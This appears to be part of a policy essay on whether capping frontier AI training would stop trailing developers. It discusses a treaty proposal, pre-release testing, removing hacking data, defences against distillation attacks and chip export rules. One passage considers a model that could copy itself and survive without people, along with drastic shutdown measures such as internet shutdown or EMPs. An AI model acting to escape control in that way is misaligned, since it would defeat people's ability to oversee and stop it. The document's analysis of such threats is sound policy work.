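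It is less certain that researchers need ever larger training runs to discover better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more compute. He accepts that methods which need scale would slow this down, but guesses that the effect is small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their compute changes little in that time, so most of the gains they measure do not depend on a larger scale. If he is right, laboratories could keep finding better methods using models within the cap. He stresses that the numbers in his examples are made up and asks companies to publish the real ones.

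A limit on the size of each training run would still let a company run as many smaller experiments as it can afford, and experiments already take up most of the leaders' compute. The AI Futures Project's main alternative to a full pause would restrict experiments as well. Companies would have to use 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. This would probably slow the discovery of new methods, including those trailing actors copy, much more than a limit on training runs alone. But it would apply only to the companies the government regulates.

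On this evidence, 2.6 years is probably too short for a small group, but it could be about right for a laboratory that can afford 10^25 operations and learns what the leaders know.

### Defenders lose their lead

If the frontier stops advancing, defenders have nothing newer to install while attackers with trailing models catch up. The next table shows this in the worked example, assuming the trailing actor takes two years to catch up, twice its one-year lag, as in Gan's main example.

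| | At the halt | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, and defenders who deploy at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trailing actor | 80 | 88 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| Defenders who take 18 months | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Under a cap, defenders who deploy at once lose their whole 20-point lead. Slow defenders go from 10 points behind the attacker to slightly ahead after 18 months, because they have time to install what already exists. A cap therefore leaves the best-protected organisations somewhat worse off but could help a hospital that updates slowly, though not one that never updates.

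Attackers may only need AI as capable as the defenders'. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, the danger is greatest when each side can find about half of the flaws. A cap at that point could keep both sides there. Defenders would still have some advantages, such as more chips and the chance to keep searching the same code, but they would not get the better AI model that could have found the remaining flaws.

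The same problem arises with loss of control. Gan imagines two countries racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the first to succeed ends the danger from the other's AI, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%, and a two-year pause by both countries, spent on safety research, cuts it to 7%. If the second country's programme carries on instead, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 79%. The probabilities are invented, but they show how much the benefit of a pause can depend on somebody dealing with the trailing actor afterwards.

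A limit on the leader alone can increase the total danger. In the same scenario, if we ignore the follower, a ceiling on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the chance that either country's AI causes one from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

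### Where the cap has to be

Barnett gives two conditions for a limit on training compute to work. Advanced models must require large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and models trained below the limit must not be dangerous. A cap set below a dangerous level can meet the second condition for a while. Nobody would have a dangerous model to publish, sell or lose to a thief, so a trailing actor would have to get past the cap through its own research. But the cap has to apply to everyone able to do that research, and a compute cap has to keep falling. Barnett thinks governments would also need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

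If a cap is set above a dangerous level, the dangerous model still exists and trailing actors can keep copying it. In the worked example, the trailing actor reaches the dangerous level of 90 in six months if there is no cap, and in nearly eight if the frontier stops at 100.

A cap imposed in December 2026 would come too late for the hacking levels that open-weight models have already reached. It would also do little to keep them from the level OpenAI calls Critical, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September. An open-weight developer six months behind the frontier would be about three months from that level, and under the simple model's inputs, a halt would delay the developer by less than a month.

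The case for a cap is stronger for abilities that no model has yet. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the top specialists needed to make a new biological weapon, so a cap might still prevent models from gaining that ability. The same is true of superintelligence, which Plan A is mainly meant to delay. But Plan A would let AI reach the level of top human experts before pausing, and a model that capable could presumably help a novice make a known pathogen. The five-year pause would give trailing actors time to reach that level too.

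## What would have to be controlled besides the frontier?

If developers behind the frontier can reach a dangerous level of AI even when the frontier is capped, governments would have to control something else, such as smaller training runs, chips, research or the release of model weights. Proposals range from a treaty covering nearly all of these to a developer leaving hacking material out of its training data.

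### Why Barnett wants some models never trained

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they one day decided they had to. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is broad enough to include models that only speed up AI research. A ban on directly harmful models alone would permit these models. But they could find more efficient training methods, and people could then train a banned model on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

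The definition is hard to apply. Most good coding models help AI researchers a little, so a regulator would have to decide how much help is substantial and guess how much more a model could help if someone modified it later. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure this and recommends acting early for that reason. There may not be much time, since Anthropic already says it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

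A government could instead let such a model exist and control who runs it, but Barnett thinks this would be much harder. Running a model takes so few chips that inspectors would have to extend their checks from large data centres to small clusters everywhere. If the government ordered the developer to delete the model, rival states could not verify the deletion. Copies may have been moved elsewhere before monitoring began, and a developer that wanted to keep one could extract the weights from its own secure hardware more easily than a thief could. Barnett concludes that nobody should train such a model.

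If the model could also copy itself and survive without people, even drastic action might fail. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground, but some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

### The 2025 treaty proposal

The rules Barnett has in mind come from a draft treaty by the same institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

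| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs starting at 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the 10^27 that Aguirre would allow in *Keep the Future Human*. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would have been illegal. The treaty would therefore prohibit models of a kind that developers behind the frontier were already publishing when it was proposed.

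To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and put them in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips anywhere else. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even in low-precision arithmetic, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

Better training methods would undermine this limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as the original 10^24-operation model in under three months, and eventually an ordinary computer could do it. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this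 ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Inspectors could interview them, hear from whistleblowers, and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

Nearly every country would have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. An agreement between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. Participating countries would deny chips to those that stayed out, and could escalate from sanctions to disrupting their projects.

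Even the full treaty, which could stop more dangerous models from appearing, would not stop people from using hacking models they have already downloaded. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.4, takes up about 375 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. It would fit in the memory of half a dozen H100s, well under the 16 that the treaty permits.

A group might also evade the treaty by training one model across many small clusters, each of them legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies.

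Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign. For now, Barnett recommends much milder measures. Governments would require new chips to report their location, steer small buyers towards renting chips instead of owning them, and keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places. These measures would make a later ban easier to enforce, though they wouldn't stop anyone from building a model.

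### Testing before release

Short of a treaty, a government could require tests before a developer publishes a model's weights. A three-month review of every open model would increase the lag behind the frontier in hacking from the present 4–7 months to 7–10, if all the important developers complied. To keep a dangerous model from spreading at all, the government would also need the power to block its release.

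Kimi K3 shows how little testing does without the power to block a release. Days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights, UK AISI / CAISI reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot released the weights anyway, according to TechInformed. The short warning was useful to defenders, but they would have needed months to act on it.

Attackers would also respond to a rule in one country by using models from another. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, calls this "safety arbitrage" and suggests that the United States and China agree on common guidelines for what models may output on hacking, chemistry and biology. For open models, such guidelines would have to cover whether to publish the model, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. Qi Haotian, responding in the same collection, objects to broad limits on the spread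 of capabilities, partly because they could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries. Qi would restrict specific high-risk uses instead, which is easier with a closed model than with a downloaded one.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. During training, the company noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising, although nobody had set out to teach it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

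Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the target run code of its choice, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin reports these results, all of them Moonshot's own:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
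| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the hacking material left in | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but took away only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Much of hacking is understanding code, so a model that programs well will probably remain good at hacking. The released version still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on hacking tasks again, or switch to DeepSeek's open model, which seems slightly better at hacking, based on Moonshot's test.

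Removing data might work better against biological weapons if the details of making a pathogen are easier to separate from the rest of biology than hacking is from programming. Moonshot's experiment offers no evidence on that.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot was applying the reasoning of frontier-only control to its own releases. A developer that follows this principle can publish a model as dangerous as the frontier was three months earlier, however dangerous that was.

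### Making distillation harder

American officials regard distillation as central to how Chinese laboratories keep up. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers and resellers to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

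In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If a laboratory had been collecting 100 billion tokens, as MiniMax may have done, a 90% cut would leave it 10 billion, more than twice what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil R1, while a 99% cut would leave only 1 billion.

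There are signs that safeguards against distillation are working. Zhipu AI missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because distillation had become harder, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But labs that can't copy as much have more reason to find their own methods. Zhipu AI released the smaller GLM-5.4 in November, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

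Gan's simple model gives a rough estimate of how far safeguards against distillation could set followers back. If the share of the gap that a follower closes each month by copying is halved, its lag eventually doubles. So if half of all copying is distillation and safeguards stop all of it, a six-month lag would grow to nearly nine months after a year and eventually approach 12. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also mentions a lag of up to nine months, under the combined pressure of distillation safeguards and chip controls.

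### The rule on renting chips abroad

American export controls had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still use them by renting computing power in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres that use advanced chips to have a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing chip export restrictions (BIS (2026)).

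The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. A longer interval would give the frontier more time to pull ahead of Moonshot's best published model. K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when its weights came out. If Moonshot published a model that close every six months, its best model would be two to eight months behind, or five on average. With yearly releases, it would be two to 14 months behind, or eight on average. The true effect could be larger, because less compute probably means weaker models, or smaller, because another laboratory may publish a good model in between.

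The rule does nothing about models that are already public. A criminal who wants to run one needs far less than "significant" computing power and may not be in China. The rule classifies customers by where they are headquartered, regardless of what they are building, so it will also delay a Chinese company's harmless research.

### The cost of extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn against restrictions of this kind in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The treaty would be highly extraordinary by this standard, because it would restrict thousands of researchers who have harmed nobody in order to prevent something that has never happened. Export controls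 on chips are modest by the same standard. Kapoor and Narayanan also think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect strict controls to keep getting stricter. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with uranium as a physical bottleneck, and AI has no equivalent. As long as open models are only months behind, a government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading has to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop. They recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and online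 banking now depends on encryption.

Like Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan would rather prepare society for capabilities that will spread anyway. They want security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of DNA orders. Automated tools that find flaws faster than any person have been free for years, and people came to use them mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes can be painful. In the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that preparation needs many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly.

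They may undervalue a delay of a few months. In the five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, users of Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, so another three months could protect a lot of software. But they are right that relying on controls alone is dangerous. If controls are the only protection and one cheaper training method defeats them, the damage will be worse because nobody has prepared.

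The disagreement about biology is harder to resolve. Scher and colleagues think at least one new technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Kapoor and Narayanan respond to this kind of argument that an attacker needs more than information. Attackers also need things like materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can control without restricting AI. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, described earlier, somewhat supports their view for models from mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about a model that can guide someone through the practical difficulties.

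### Keeping AI from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should still keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. Rivals may be able to deter a state from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage its data centres. Terrorists are much harder to deter, so governments have to deny them the capability. The three expect rival powers to share an interest in doing this, as they long have in keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. Besides the controls on chips, weights and safeguards mentioned earlier, they would have governments license chip sales.

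China has shown some interest in controls of this kind. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure, as AsiaOne reported. But checking compliance is harder than agreeing on the aim. In the collection that includes Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made nuclear arms control more manageable. Governments have never agreed on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

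The strategy also depends on the weights staying secret. It is already too late for much of hacking, since anyone can download K3.1 Pro. The strategy could still work for abilities that no open model has, such as replacing the specialists needed to make a new pathogen. Its supporters would have to persuade every leading developer, including Chinese ones, not to publish a model with that ability, even once the model was no longer among the most advanced.

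### Which assumption each measure would repair

Frontier-only control rests on several assumptions, and each measure helps with a different one.

| Measure | Assumption it would help to repair | How |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty limits on training and research | Only AI near the frontier is dangerous. | The limits also cover smaller training runs, and slow the progress that makes old capabilities cheap. |
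| Removing dangerous training data | Only AI near the frontier is dangerous. | A trailing model can be generally capable but worse at one dangerous task. |
| Safeguards against distillation | Trailing actors arrive only after a lag. | They have less to copy. |
| The rule on remote use of chips | Trailing actors arrive only after a lag. | Chinese laboratories train and release models more slowly. |
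| A waiting period before release | The lag is long enough to prepare. | Defenders get the extra months. |
| Tests with a power to refuse release | Nobody publishes dangerous weights. | A model that fails stays closed. |
| Better security for weights | Nobody steals the best weights. | Theft becomes harder. |
| Preparing hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Preparation can reduce the harm. | An attacker with the same model achieves less. |

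The chip rule and the companies' safeguards against distillation are already in force, and both mainly delay the spread of AI capabilities. A delay of some months is valuable when someone will fix the vulnerable software. It helps much less if the danger is a pathogen and nobody is building a defence against it. In that case a government would have to prevent the model from being built, keep its weights closed, or make the remaining steps of an attack harder, which is the only option left once the weights are public.
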